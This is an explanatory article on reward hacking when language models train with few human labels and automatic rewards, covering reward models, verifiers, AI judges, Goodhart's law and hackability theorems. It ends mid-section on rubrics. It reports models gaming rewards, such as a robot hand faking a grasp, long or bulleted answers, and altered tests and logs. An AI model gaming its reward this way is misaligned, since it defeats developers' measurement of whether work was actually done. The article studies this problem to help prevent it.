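# Reward hacking when human labels are few and the reward is automatic

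## What it means to train on a few human labels and an automatic reward

In reinforcement learning, a system produces outputs, each output receives a score, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of language models, the systems behind chat assistants, use reinforcement learning after first training them to predict text.

People are slow to score a system's behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes direct human scoring as prohibitively expensive for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Developers therefore usually collect a small number of human judgements, or labels, and use an automatic score in place of the rest. This saves a great deal of money, but training then pushes up the automatic score, which gives people what they wanted only to the extent that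 the score matches it.

### Policies, rewards and reward models

The model being trained is the *policy*. Given an input x, it assigns each possible output y a probability π(y | x), and training changes these probabilities. The *true reward* is how good an output is by the standard people intend, which developers seldom observe directly. Training instead raises the *proxy reward*, an automatic score. Some experiments also have a *gold reward*, a trusted score that stands in for the true reward when researchers measure the effects of training. Christiano and colleagues used the built-in scores of simulated robotics tasks and Atari games this way, hiding them from the learning system and using them to measure its performance.

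A common proxy is the *reward model*, a model fitted to human judgements that predicts a score for any output. The judgements are usually comparisons: a person looks at two outputs for the same input and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns scores into a predicted choice:

P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B))

Here r is the score. Equal scores give A an even chance of being chosen, a lead of one point gives it about a 73% chance, and a lead of two points about 88%. To fit the model, developers adjust r to make the choices people made as probable as possible under the formula. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), points out that only differences between scores matter. Adding ten points to every output's score changes no prediction, so a reward model's score has no meaning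 on its own.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) means training a policy against such a reward model. In the standard pipeline developers first fine-tune a language model on human demonstrations, then fit a reward model to comparisons, then use reinforcement learning to raise the reward model's score. During the last stage they subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀, so that training maximises

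average proxy reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The *KL divergence* measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average of ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the outputs that the trained policy produces, and its unit is the nat. Suppose training puts all the probability on a single output that the starting policy produced one time in a hundred. The policy has then moved ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. The penalty exists because the reward model is imperfect, and a policy that drifts far from its starting point may come to exploit the imperfections.

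A simpler way to use a proxy, without changing the policy, is *best-of-n* sampling. The system draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. With n = 1 this is ordinary sampling, and a larger n selects more strongly for whatever the proxy measures.

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) trains on tasks whose answers a program can check, either against a known answer or by running a test. This check replaces the reward model. In the loop that Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe in *DE-Venus*, a software framework for RLVR with fewer labels, the policy samples several attempts at a question, a verifier evaluates the final answers, and an optimiser reinforces the attempts that score better than the rest of their group. The common version subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.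 If two attempts out of eight are right, the right ones get about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. If all eight get the same reward, every result is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question.

In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) list three sources of automatic reward: reward models, verifiers and AI judges, which are language models whose verdicts replace those of human raters. They argue that all three share a structural weakness, because each reduces a standard with many parts to one number and gives very different outputs the same score. The description is fair, but it doesn't predict which of the three will fail first on a given task.

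### Rewards that arrive only some of the time

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, called the problem of learning from a few true scores *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*. An agent (a system that acts in some environment) observes its reward on only a small fraction of its episodes (complete attempts at the task) or of the steps within them, but its performance is judged on all of them. According to a footnote, much of the paper's discussion of the problem comes from an earlier informal essay by Paul Christiano, one of the paper's six authors.

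The labelled episodes can be chosen at random, or the agent can request the reward on the episodes where it would be most useful. Amodei and colleagues thought the second case more interesting, with the goal of using few requests and little training time. As a baseline, they proposed discarding the unlabelled episodes and running ordinary reinforcement learning on the rest, which would generally be very slow. The challenge is to use the unlabelled episodes to learn almost as quickly and robustly as if every episode had a label.

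Learning from a few human labels requires proxies, and knowledge of when each proxy holds. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot whose real reward is a detailed human evaluation. The robot might find that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the evaluation well, and later that a check for visible dirt predicts it nearly as well and is even easier to do. They also hoped that a reliable but sparse true reward would discourage concealment. If the robot hides a mess under the rug, the user's reaction no longer predicts the real evaluation, and the robot loses an easy way to tell how it is doing.

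This hope depends on the robot still receiving true rewards while it learns. If the owner did all the detailed evaluations before training began, no later score distinguishes a clean floor from one with dirt hidden under the rug.

Current work on language models uses the same name and most of the same structure. *TraPO* (2025) defines semi-supervised RLVR as training with true answers for some questions and, for the rest, a proxy reward that estimates correctness from the model's own confidence or consensus. In its experiments, training with 10% of the labels worked nearly as well as training with all of them. One such proxy is the *majority-vote reward*. For example, the policy might answer a question sixteen times and reach the same number in nine attempts. That number becomes a *pseudo-label*, a label that a model assigns and training treats as if a person had given it. The nine attempts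 get a reward of 1 and the other seven get 0, whether or not the number is right.

Labelled questions can still be either drawn at random or requested during training. In semi-supervised RLVR they are normally fixed beforehand, but in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) let the training procedure choose which questions annotators label, with a budget of 20% in the main experiments. Commercial labelling budgets can be smaller in absolute terms. One business task reported by Yang and colleagues had 500 labels in total.

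### Reference answers and ratings

A budget of 500 labels can mean two very different things, and the literature often uses the one word for both.

Once someone has written a *reference answer*, such as the solution to a maths problem or the tests that a piece of code must pass, a program can use it to score any attempt at that question, including attempts nobody has seen. A *rating* applies only to the particular output that a person read and judged. If another answer to the same question differs only by one false sentence, the old rating can't be used to detect the error. Comparisons are also ratings in this sense, because they cover only the two outputs compared.

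Reference answers can be used to score many more outputs than the same number of human ratings. If a model attempts each of 1,000 questions eight times per pass and makes ten passes through the set, the 1,000 reference answers are enough to score all 80,000 outputs. A thousand ratings cover only 1,000 outputs, and a reward model has to estimate the scores of the rest.

Yang and colleagues note that reference answers take a lot of labour to construct, especially in fields where expertise is scarce, and that the programs that compare outputs with them can make mistakes. Many requests, such as those for a summary or a piece of advice, have no single right answer. The check also usually covers only the final answer, so a correct guess with invented reasoning earns the same reward as a correct answer reached by sound reasoning. A reward based on a reference answer is still a proxy, but its assessment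 of the final answer does not become less reliable when the policy changes.

Human ratings can become outdated as training continues. Christiano and colleagues normally collected comparisons throughout training, but as a test they also trained reward models only on comparisons gathered at the beginning. On the video game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. The early comparisons had captured only part of the true reward, and the agent maximised that part.

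### What counts as reward hacking

*Reward hacking*, or proxy gaming, is raising the proxy reward with outputs that do not improve the true reward, or that lower it. The Pong volleys are one case. OpenAI's post announcing the same project, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes a better-known one. People compared clips of a simulated robot hand and chose the one in which it came closer to grasping an object. The hand ended up between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be grasping it. To fix this, the researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that the evaluators could estimate depth.

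The human judgement itself was wrong there. A reward model that reproduced the evaluators' choices perfectly would still have favoured the false grasp, and more comparisons from the same camera would only have reinforced the error. A human label is usually good evidence about the true reward, but it can be wrong about anything the rater could not see. The same method also did very well with few labels. About 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, and on eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward.

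Researchers disagree about exactly what counts as reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It calls a proxy reward hackable if the proxy ranks one policy above another that the true reward ranks higher. Suppose a robot should clean three rooms of equal value. A proxy that rewards it equally for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no plan that scores higher on those two rooms is worse overall. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. The paper also shows that when policies may mix their actions in any proportions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. Nearly every proxy in use is therefore hackable,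 but this doesn't show whether a particular model has gamed its reward.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, instead define hacking as an event. The proxy must first correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, typically the one that training starts from. This rules out scores that were never reasonable proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. Hacking occurs if optimising the proxy then produces a policy with lower true reward than the base policy, so a mediocre policy that still matches or beats the base policy does not count.

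Suppose 60% of an assistant's answers are good before training, 72% halfway through and 66% at the end, while the proxy reward rises throughout. The second half of training is *overoptimisation*, the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, no hacking has occurred, because 66% is more than 60%. But the share of good answers has fallen six points since the midpoint, and some of the final answers may score well because of padding or a confident tone. The broader sense of reward hacking is more useful to someone with few labels because it covers those answers even before the average falls below its starting point. However, it groups together different kinds of failure. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, includes the exploitation of learned rewards, visible test cases and the execution environment,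 as well as the neglect of any unmeasured quality.

Other things go wrong in training that are not reward hacking, and they call for different repairs.

A noisy label is a judgement that is wrong by chance. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. Such errors have no consistent direction, so more labels average them out. The false grasp was a consistent error, so a policy could exploit it.

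Ordinary error is a bad output that the reward did not encourage. For example, an assistant may give the wrong year for a treaty because its training text contained little about it. If wrong years then become more common because a confident wrong date scores higher than a hesitant right one, the mistake has become reward hacking. To tell the two apart, one usually has to know how the reward scored the output and whether similar outputs became more common during training.

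A model can also fail to learn. On the game Qbert, the agent that Christiano and colleagues trained on real human feedback never beat the first level, and they suspected that short clips of the game were confusing to judge. Failure to learn is easier to notice than reward hacking because scores are low on every measure. During reward hacking, the proxy reward rises, as it does when training succeeds.

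### An invented example

In this invented example, a company wants to improve an assistant that answers customers' questions. It has 20,000 questions and can pay for 1,000 human judgements. For each judgement, one person rates an output, chooses between two outputs, or writes a reference answer to a question. In practice these would differ in price, but the example treats them as equal.

The company uses 600 judgements before training to build or test its automatic reward. It reserves another 200, the *watch set*, for scoring outputs produced during training. The last 200, the *audit set*, are used only once, on the finished model. The watch and audit sets are separate because a judgement used to decide when to stop training, or which version to keep, is no longer independent evidence about the chosen version.

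Both reserves are set-aside staff time rather than ratings, because the outputs to be rated will not exist until training produces them. Even if each of the first 600 judgements goes to a different question, 19,400 questions enter training without a human judgement. At eight attempts per question, a single pass through the set produces 160,000 outputs, and the automatic reward scores all of them.

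## Finding what the labels leave undetermined

Before choosing an automatic reward, developers can list what their human labels leave undetermined. Most of these gaps come from how people collected the labels: which outputs raters received, what they had to decide, what they could see, and who replied. Training tends to expose the same gaps later, after the policy has already shifted towards outputs that the labels don't cover.

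### How a set of labels can be incomplete

There may be too few labels to determine the reward model's weights. Liu and colleagues describe a basic reward model whose score is a weighted sum of numerical features that a language model computes for each output. Meta's LLaMA 7B computes 4,096 of these features. Each comparison constrains the weights only through the difference between two outputs' features. With 600 comparisons, the weights can still change in at least 3,496 independent directions without altering any prediction about the labelled pairs. Developers usually choose among the remaining possibilities using a default, such as a preference for small weights, that doesn't come from the raters' labels.

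In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Those comparisons covered a broad range of written instructions, and a narrower task can need fewer. Christiano and colleagues taught a robot to do a backflip with about 900. But small samples contain chance patterns. If the better answers among the invented company's 600 judgements happen to have more bullet points, a policy can raise its score by turning everything into bullet points.

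Labels can also be missing for whole kinds of input. Suppose all 600 of the invented judgements concern deliveries, while the 20,000 questions include billing disputes. The reward model still scores every billing answer, based on whatever distinguished good delivery answers, such as a definite date. Training may then favour an assistant that promises a refund by Friday when no refund is due, and another thousand judgements about deliveries would not correct this.

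Sometimes the labels cover the right inputs but don't capture an important quality. If raters pick the more helpful and polite of two answers without seeing the company's terms of sale, their choices give almost no information about whether an answer states the terms correctly. An assistant can then get more reward by telling customers what they hope to hear. Labels may also fail to separate a goal from a means to it. Raters may like a clarifying question because it usually leads to a solution, but an assistant rewarded for clarifying questions may just keep asking them. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows in a small mathematical example that even a slight reward for an intermediate step can make it optimal to stay there instead of going on to the goal.

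Some outputs get no label because nobody available can judge them. The invented company's staff can check an answer about opening hours in seconds, but they can't check a forty-step network configuration procedure, so they skip it. The reward model then has to extrapolate from short, simple answers to long technical ones. If the more technical short answers tended to be better, the policy can raise its score with procedures that look expert but don't work. Raters who judge such procedures anyway may mislabel them.

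The hardest gap to notice is when labels are missing for reasons connected with quality. Statisticians call such data *missing not at random*. Suppose the invented company uses ratings that customers leave at the end of a chat. Under the current answer style, 70 customers in 100 get their problem solved, and a fifth of customers leave a rating whether or not their problem was solved. That gives 14 good ratings and 6 bad ones, or 70% approval. A vaguer style solves only 60 problems in 100. A fifth of the satisfied customers still leave a rating, but only one in twenty of the unhappy ones does, because most of them give up and close the window. The vaguer style therefore gets 12 good ratings and 2 bad ones, or 86% approval. Training on these ratings favours answers that make dissatisfied customers leave without rating the chat. Having ten times as many customers wouldn't fix this, since approval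 of the vaguer style would still be about 86%.

Drawing outputs at random and having someone rate every one addresses missing kinds of input and missing replies. It doesn't help with a quality that the raters' instructions omit or that the raters cannot assess.

### Why selection favours errors

Training makes an output rarer when the reward scores it too low and more common when the reward scores it too high. Errors that score outputs too high therefore come to affect a larger share of what the policy produces.

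Gao and colleagues list the winning answers to a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", as the number of candidates grows. A small reward model served as the proxy and a larger one as the gold reward. At best-of-10, the winner was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. At best-of-100, it was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. At best-of-30,000, a sentence about a pothole won with a gold reward of 0.55, higher than the sponge's, so the gold reward in such experiments is evidently fallible too.

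The general pattern is Goodhart's law, formulated by the economist Charles Goodhart in 1975 and now usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish several mechanisms behind it in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). In the simplest, which they call *regressional*, selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. They call this effect unavoidable whenever the proxy is inexact.

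The size of the effect is easy to work out in a simple case. Let the proxy reward be U = V + Z, where V is the true reward and Z is noise that is independent of it. Both are normal with mean zero, and their variances are σ² and τ². Because Z varies independently of V, the covariance of V and U is just σ². The variance of U is σ² + τ². For jointly normal quantities, the expected value of one given the other is a straight line whose slope is the covariance divided by the variance, so

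E[V | U = u] = u × σ² / (σ² + τ²)

If quality and noise have equal variances, the slope is one half, and an output with a proxy reward of 4 has an expected true reward of 2. If the noise has three times the variance of quality, the expected true reward is 1. The proxy overstates the gain in both cases, but the slope is always positive. Harder selection therefore keeps raising the expected true reward, and a developer who faces only this kind of error should still choose the output with the highest score. Gao and colleagues prove the same identity and point out that normal noise cannot fully explain their experiments, because the gold reward first rose and then fell.

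*Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that a Bayesian estimate can correct regressional error by pulling high scores towards typical values, if its assumptions about the noise are sound. In the example with equal variances, this means halving every score. The developer gets a forecast that isn't inflated, but the ranking doesn't change, so best-of-n picks the same output.

The reassuring result also depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) considers errors that follow a power law, under which huge errors are far more common than under a normal distribution. If the true reward has a thinner tail than the error, the proxy and the true reward are negatively correlated among the highest-scoring outputs. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that when errors are independent of the true reward and have a sufficiently heavy tail, the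 expected true reward of the selected outputs returns to the average for unselected outputs as the score required for selection rises without limit, because selection then finds large errors rather than better outputs.

Even so, selection with independent error can't do worse on average than choosing an output at random. A better output has at least as good a chance of reaching a given score as a worse one, so the outputs that reach it are at least as good on average as the rest. Selection can do worse than random choice only if the large errors occur on bad outputs.

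### When a rare output scores very high

Such errors are typical of what Manheim and Garrabrant call *extremal* Goodhart, in which selection pushes outputs into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. The proxy may be a simplification that was accurate enough on ordinary cases, or the relation itself may change, as when a wind gauge reads too low above the speeds it was designed for. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and selection then favours answers longer than any in the data. They had seen optimised policies produce very long answers when short ones would have been better.

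A small change to the calculation above shows how much a rare error matters. In this invented case, quality and noise are still both standard normal, but one output in a thousand contains an exploit. The exploit adds 10 points to the output's proxy reward and sets its true reward to −3.

| Outputs drawn (n) | Chance of at least one exploit | Average proxy reward of the winner | Average true reward if exploits did not exist | Average true reward with exploits |
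|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 2.3 | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.2 | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 8.3 | 2.29 | −1.05 |

If the batch contains an exploit, the exploit nearly always wins. At n = 1,000 the expected true reward is therefore about 0.368 × 2.29 − 0.632 × 3, or −1.05. A team that tried best-of-10 and then best-of-100 would see both the proxy and the true reward improve, and would have no reason to expect the true reward to collapse at best-of-1,000.

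The usual check on a proxy, its correlation with true reward, would not reveal the problem, because the correlation across all outputs is 0.71 without exploits and 0.67 with them. A random sample of 600 labelled outputs has a 55% chance of containing no exploits and a 12% chance of containing two or more. The company would need about 3,000 labels for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Exploits would come up often during training, however. If they are equally common on every question, the 160,000 outputs in one pass through the invented company's 20,000 questions contain about 160 of them. Under the group comparison common in RLVR, an exploit among eight attempts gets a relative score of about +2.5, compared with +1.6 for the best attempt in an ordinary group. Each update makes similar outputs more likely, so their share rises above one in a thousand.

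Staff can find exploits with far fewer labels if they rate the outputs with the highest reward. Suppose the company draws 1,000 outputs for each of ten questions and its staff rate only the highest-reward output for each question. About six of the ten would be exploits. This works because the example has a single exploit, which gets a very high reward and which the starting policy already produces. Rating these ten outputs gives little information about an exploit that only appears after a week of training.

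### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Skalse and colleagues proved that a proxy reward can be unhackable only if it orders all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant.

An invented example with three possible outputs shows why the condition is so hard to meet. Outputs A, B and C have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and proxy rewards of 0, 1.5 and 2. The proxy ranks the outputs correctly, but it can still misrank policies, because a policy's value is the average reward of its outputs, weighted by their probabilities. A policy that always produces B has a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 1.5. A policy that produces C 70% of the time and A otherwise gets 1.4 on both, so it has a higher true reward than the first policy but a lower proxy reward. Only a proxy reward of exactly 1 for B would remove every such reversal.

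The theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an *open* subset, which is roughly a policy together with every sufficiently small change to its probabilities. It still applies if we consider only policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy, because Skalse and colleagues show that this smaller set also contains an open subset. The set of all policies within a fixed KL divergence of a starting policy contains one too, provided the starting policy gives every output some probability. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later derived the theorem as a special case of a more general theory.

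The proof assumes finitely many states and actions and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. A language model writing text with a maximum length satisfies this if the state includes everything written so far. But the theorem also requires the policy set to contain an open subset. A network with billions of parameters can represent only a small part of the possible policies over long texts, and changing one probability usually changes many others. Its policy set contains no open subset, so strictly the theorem does not cover it. For infinite policy sets without an open subset, Skalse and colleagues found one example that allows an interesting unhackable proxy and one that does not. Their results therefore don't establish whether an ordinary network allows one.

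For a finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues proved that there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. A developer who uses the proxy only to choose among ten finished models has such a set. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrected an oversight in this theorem, which fails if the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) all lie on a single line. The corrected theorem still doesn't help a developer find an unhackable proxy or show that the reward already in use is unhackable.

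Training on a hackable proxy can still go well. In the three-output example, maximising the proxy gives a policy that always produces C, which is also the best policy by the true reward. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, since it counts reversals that would never come up in training. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. The proxy would undervalue this, but it isn't a realistic worry. They also cite 2022 experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising hand-built proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. For someone with 600 labels, the theorem is a good reason not to rely on finding a perfectly safe proxy, but how soon an imperfect one will fail is an empirical question.

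### Proxies that leave out something people value

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied a more specific fault, a proxy that entirely omits some of what a person values. In their model, the person values several attributes of the world, all of which draw on limited resources. A robot receives a proxy that depends on only some of these attributes and increases that proxy step by step towards its maximum.

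Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but their proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Limited attention and screen space cap the sum of the four squared attributes at 100, and no attribute can fall below zero. Suppose, with invented starting values, that revenue and engagement are each 3 and diversity and well-being are each 6.4, for a total value of about 18.8. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, where all four attributes equal 5, and then falls. The proxy reaches its maximum when revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero, which gives a total of 14.1.

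At first the trade is worthwhile because diversity and well-being are plentiful. Nothing in the proxy changes when the trade stops being worthwhile, so the system keeps making it.

The theorem generalises this. For any level of value, however low, a robot that pushes the proxy to its limit will end at or below that level if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every proxy that increases with each attribute it includes, and for every method of optimisation. The main condition is, loosely, that a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. This condition is met if every attribute has diminishing returns and some technical conditions hold.

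Three of the theorem's assumptions fit the training of language models badly. First, the proxy must reach its maximum, but real training usually stops well before then, and the theorem can't be used to predict when the decline begins. Second, the loss can become arbitrarily large only if an omitted attribute can fall without limit. In the example above, the attribute can't fall below zero, and an assistant's answer can contain only so many false statements. Third, the theorem requires the proxy to omit the attribute completely. A reward model fitted to general preferences usually reflects most qualities at least slightly, because accurate answers tend to differ from inaccurate ones in other ways that raters notice.

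Training can realistically improve a quality that the reward covers at the expense of one that it omits. An assistant might have 100 words per answer and a reward that covers warmth but not accuracy. Many answers waste words before training, so both warmth and accuracy can improve for a while. Later, reassurance may gradually replace the conditions that apply to a refund. A developer who sees an omitted quality improve early in training can't assume that it will keep improving.

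One remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examined is for the robot to hold every omitted attribute at its starting value. Gains on a suitable proxy are then real gains, but the robot must be able to control qualities that nobody has listed. The person can instead revise the proxy at regular intervals so that it always includes the attributes that currently matter most. This guarantees improvement in each interval if the robot moves slowly enough and never destroys resources without any gain. If the robot might destroy resources this way, the best result the person can guarantee comes from switching it off at once.

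### The proxy compression hypothesis

In their survey of reward hacking in large models, Wang and colleagues propose the *proxy compression hypothesis*, which attributes reward hacking to three forces acting together. The first is compression, the reduction of many-sided standards to single scores. The second is optimisation, which pushes the policy towards outputs where the information lost in compression matters. The third is the mutual adaptation of policy and evaluator during training, which can make their shared blind spots permanent.

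The survey also sorts exploits by what they target. Some inflate surface features such as length or politeness. Others replace the intended reasoning with a shortcut, take advantage of a judge's biases, or alter the tests and logs that produce the score.

The account explains well what the failures of different automatic rewards have in common, but it is less helpful for predicting which way a policy will move. If a valid proof and a fabricated one get the same score, the reward doesn't push the policy toward either. Something else has to push it toward fabrication, and Wang and colleagues suggest that high scores are easier to reach in the blind spots. In the rare-exploit calculation, by contrast, the bad output scores higher than every good one. Lost detail alone can't produce that ranking, because it requires a score that is wrong.

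Compression can also be harmless. In another version of Skalse and colleagues' cleaning example, the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, and the proxy counts clean rooms. For a robot that either cleans a room or doesn't, this proxy is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 points, the same proxy becomes hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 points together, above cleaning the kitchen alone. Whether the proxy is hackable therefore depends on the room values it ignores.

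Wang and colleagues offer the hypothesis partly to explain why reward hacking gets worse as models become more capable. But in an early experiment, Gao and colleagues trained policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model, and the larger policy did not overoptimise more. They tested only two sizes, however, and considered their models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. Wang and colleagues expect that kind of manipulation to appear as models become more capable.

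## Choosing and testing a reward model, an AI judge or a written check

A developer with a few hundred human judgements can score the remaining outputs in four main ways.

| Reward | How developers build it | What it assumes | Human labels needed | Outputs that exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Fit a model to human comparisons | Whatever separated the labelled answers also separates new ones | Hundreds for a narrow task, thousands for a broad one | Long, confident or heavily formatted answers |
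| Reward model with pseudo-labels | Fit a model, let it label more pairs, then refit it | The model's confident choices are mostly right | Enough for a sound first model | The same answers, sometimes with a larger advantage |
| AI judge | Instruct a language model to grade answers, with or without a *rubric* (a list of criteria) | The judge's verdicts match people's, and any rubric covers what matters | None to build, some to test | Answers that touch on every criterion, near-empty answers, text aimed at the judge |
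| Program | Write tests or a reference answer for each question | An output that passes has done the task | One reference answer or set of tests per question | Lucky guesses, code that handles only the tested cases, altered tests |

A program is usually the safest choice when it can do the job. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) compared a simple answer-checking program with a blind hand check of 200 answers to maths problems, and the two agreed on 195. The other five were correct answers that the program rejected because they weren't in the required format. Such errors leave good outputs unrewarded but don't reward bad ones. One AI judge in the same study accepted a single curly bracket as the correct answer to 63% of maths problems.

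The invented company can use a program to compare a quoted refund with the order system, but it needs a reward model or an AI judge to assess whether an explanation is clear.

### Letting a reward model label more data

Unlabelled answers cost almost nothing, so a developer can have the reward model label some itself. He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, tested this with language models that read a question and two answers, A and B, and assign a probability to each letter being the better answer. The procedure has five steps:

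1. Fit the model to the labelled comparisons, with the two answers in random order so that it doesn't learn to favour a position.
2. Run it on the unlabelled pairs. The letter with the higher probability becomes the pseudo-label, and that probability is the model's confidence.
3. Keep only the pairs with a confidence of at least 0.8.
4. Refit on the original labels and the kept pairs together, starting again from the original language model.
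5. Return to step 2 and label the whole unlabelled pool afresh, so that a better model can reverse earlier pseudo-labels.

An early error can persist through all five steps. Suppose that in 20 of the invented company's 600 comparisons, only one of the two answers has bullet points. People chose the bulleted answer in 17 of the 20, partly by luck, since over many such pairs they would choose it only 60% of the time. The fitted model now gives bulleted answers about an 85% chance of being preferred, which is above the threshold. If the unlabelled pool has 2,000 such pairs, all of them get a pseudo-label in favour of bullet points, and about 800 of those labels are wrong. In the next round's training data, the bulleted answer wins 2,017 of 2,020 pairs. The model's confidence rises from 85% to nearly 100%, although no one has judged any more pairs.

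This is the worst case, in which the model has no other information to use. Usually some of the pairs also differ in ways that outweigh the bullet points, and those pairs can correct the error. The threshold helps only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. Majority-vote rewards carry a similar risk.

He and colleagues measured the gains on RewardBench, a public test in which a reward model picks the better of two answers to each of 2,985 prompts. These are the results for Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters:

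| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 43,750 original labels | 68.8% |
| The same, plus one round of pseudo-labels | 79.0% |
| The same, after two rounds | 82.8% |
| The same, after three rounds | 84.2% |
| 175,000 original labels, no pseudo-labels | 83.7% |
| All 700,000 original labels | 86.2% |

Three rounds of pseudo-labelling raised accuracy slightly more than another 131,000 original labels did. However, the starting point favoured the method. He and colleagues chose the smaller labelled set for this model because 175,000 labels left little room for improvement. That smaller set is still about 73 times as large as the invented company's 600 judgements, and the unlabelled pairs came from the same collection of datasets as the labelled ones. He and colleagues also warn that a first model trained on too few labels could spread its errors through the later rounds.

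Average accuracy can also hide a growing bias. Three rounds of training on pseudo-labels, with no new human labels, raised the average accuracy of PairRM, a small existing reward model, from 58.0% to 70.1%. But its accuracy on the Chat Hard category fell from 53.3% to 43.0%, which is worse than guessing. He et al. attribute another model's low Chat Hard score to answer length, because longer answers tend to win in the Chat category and simpler ones in Chat Hard. If the same explanation holds for PairRM, the pseudo-labels strengthened its bias towards long answers.

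He and colleagues also used one of their enlarged reward models to label data for a single round of training on fixed pairs of answers. The resulting assistant scored 2.29 on a conversation test, compared with 1.76 when the reward model had no pseudo-labels. They did not run reinforcement learning against the enlarged model, so their results show that it ranks existing answers better, but not that it would stay reliable if a policy's outputs shifted towards its errors.

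### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Developers can use an AI judge without further training, or train it on human comparisons by rewarding each verdict that matches the human choice. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *RIGHTDIFF* that this training can make a judge's reasons worse while its verdicts improve slightly.

The researchers first used examples to teach an 8-billion-parameter model to judge in stages. The model listed the differences between two answers, separated those that mattered from surface differences such as length, turned the important ones into criteria and then chose a winner. The researchers then trained it further with reinforcement learning. To test the judges, they took comparisons on which human annotators agreed and had a larger language model write reference reasons for each preference.

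Reinforcement learning on verdicts alone raised accuracy from 74.5% to 75.1%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have seen a small improvement. But the judge found fewer of the reference reasons (54.1%, down from 68.3%), and right verdicts without matching reasons rose from 10.8% to 22.5%.

Relying on surface features such as length can make a judge less accurate, as results on two public tests show. Training on verdicts alone raised accuracy from 84.2% to 85.4% on RewardBench, but lowered it from 73.5% to 71.8% on RM-Bench, which penalises judges that are swayed by style.

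Chen and colleagues' RightDiff method multiplies two scores. The first is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, so a wrong verdict earns nothing. The second measures how well the judge's stated reasons match the reference reasons. Each stated reason can match only one reference reason, and stated reasons beyond the number of reference reasons don't count. The full method reached 77.7% accuracy and cut right verdicts for wrong reasons to 4.6%. Without the limit on the number of reasons, the judge listed 8.1 per pair instead of 3.3, so it could game this reward too by padding its list.

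The method requires a lot of data for someone with few labels. Chen and colleagues used 50,000 examples for the first stage and 5,000 comparisons for the second, all with reasons written by a large language model. Those reasons may differ from people's actual reasons for preferring an answer. Chen and colleagues used the finished judge to improve an assistant by training on fixed pairs, so it is unknown how easily a policy trained against the judge with reinforcement learning could exploit it.

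### How policies game rubrics and judges

A rubric replaces one overall judgement with several narrower ones, and a developer can read and correct it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested how well rubrics work in training, using a 7-billion-parameter model and medical and science questions that each had their own rubric. One AI judge decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

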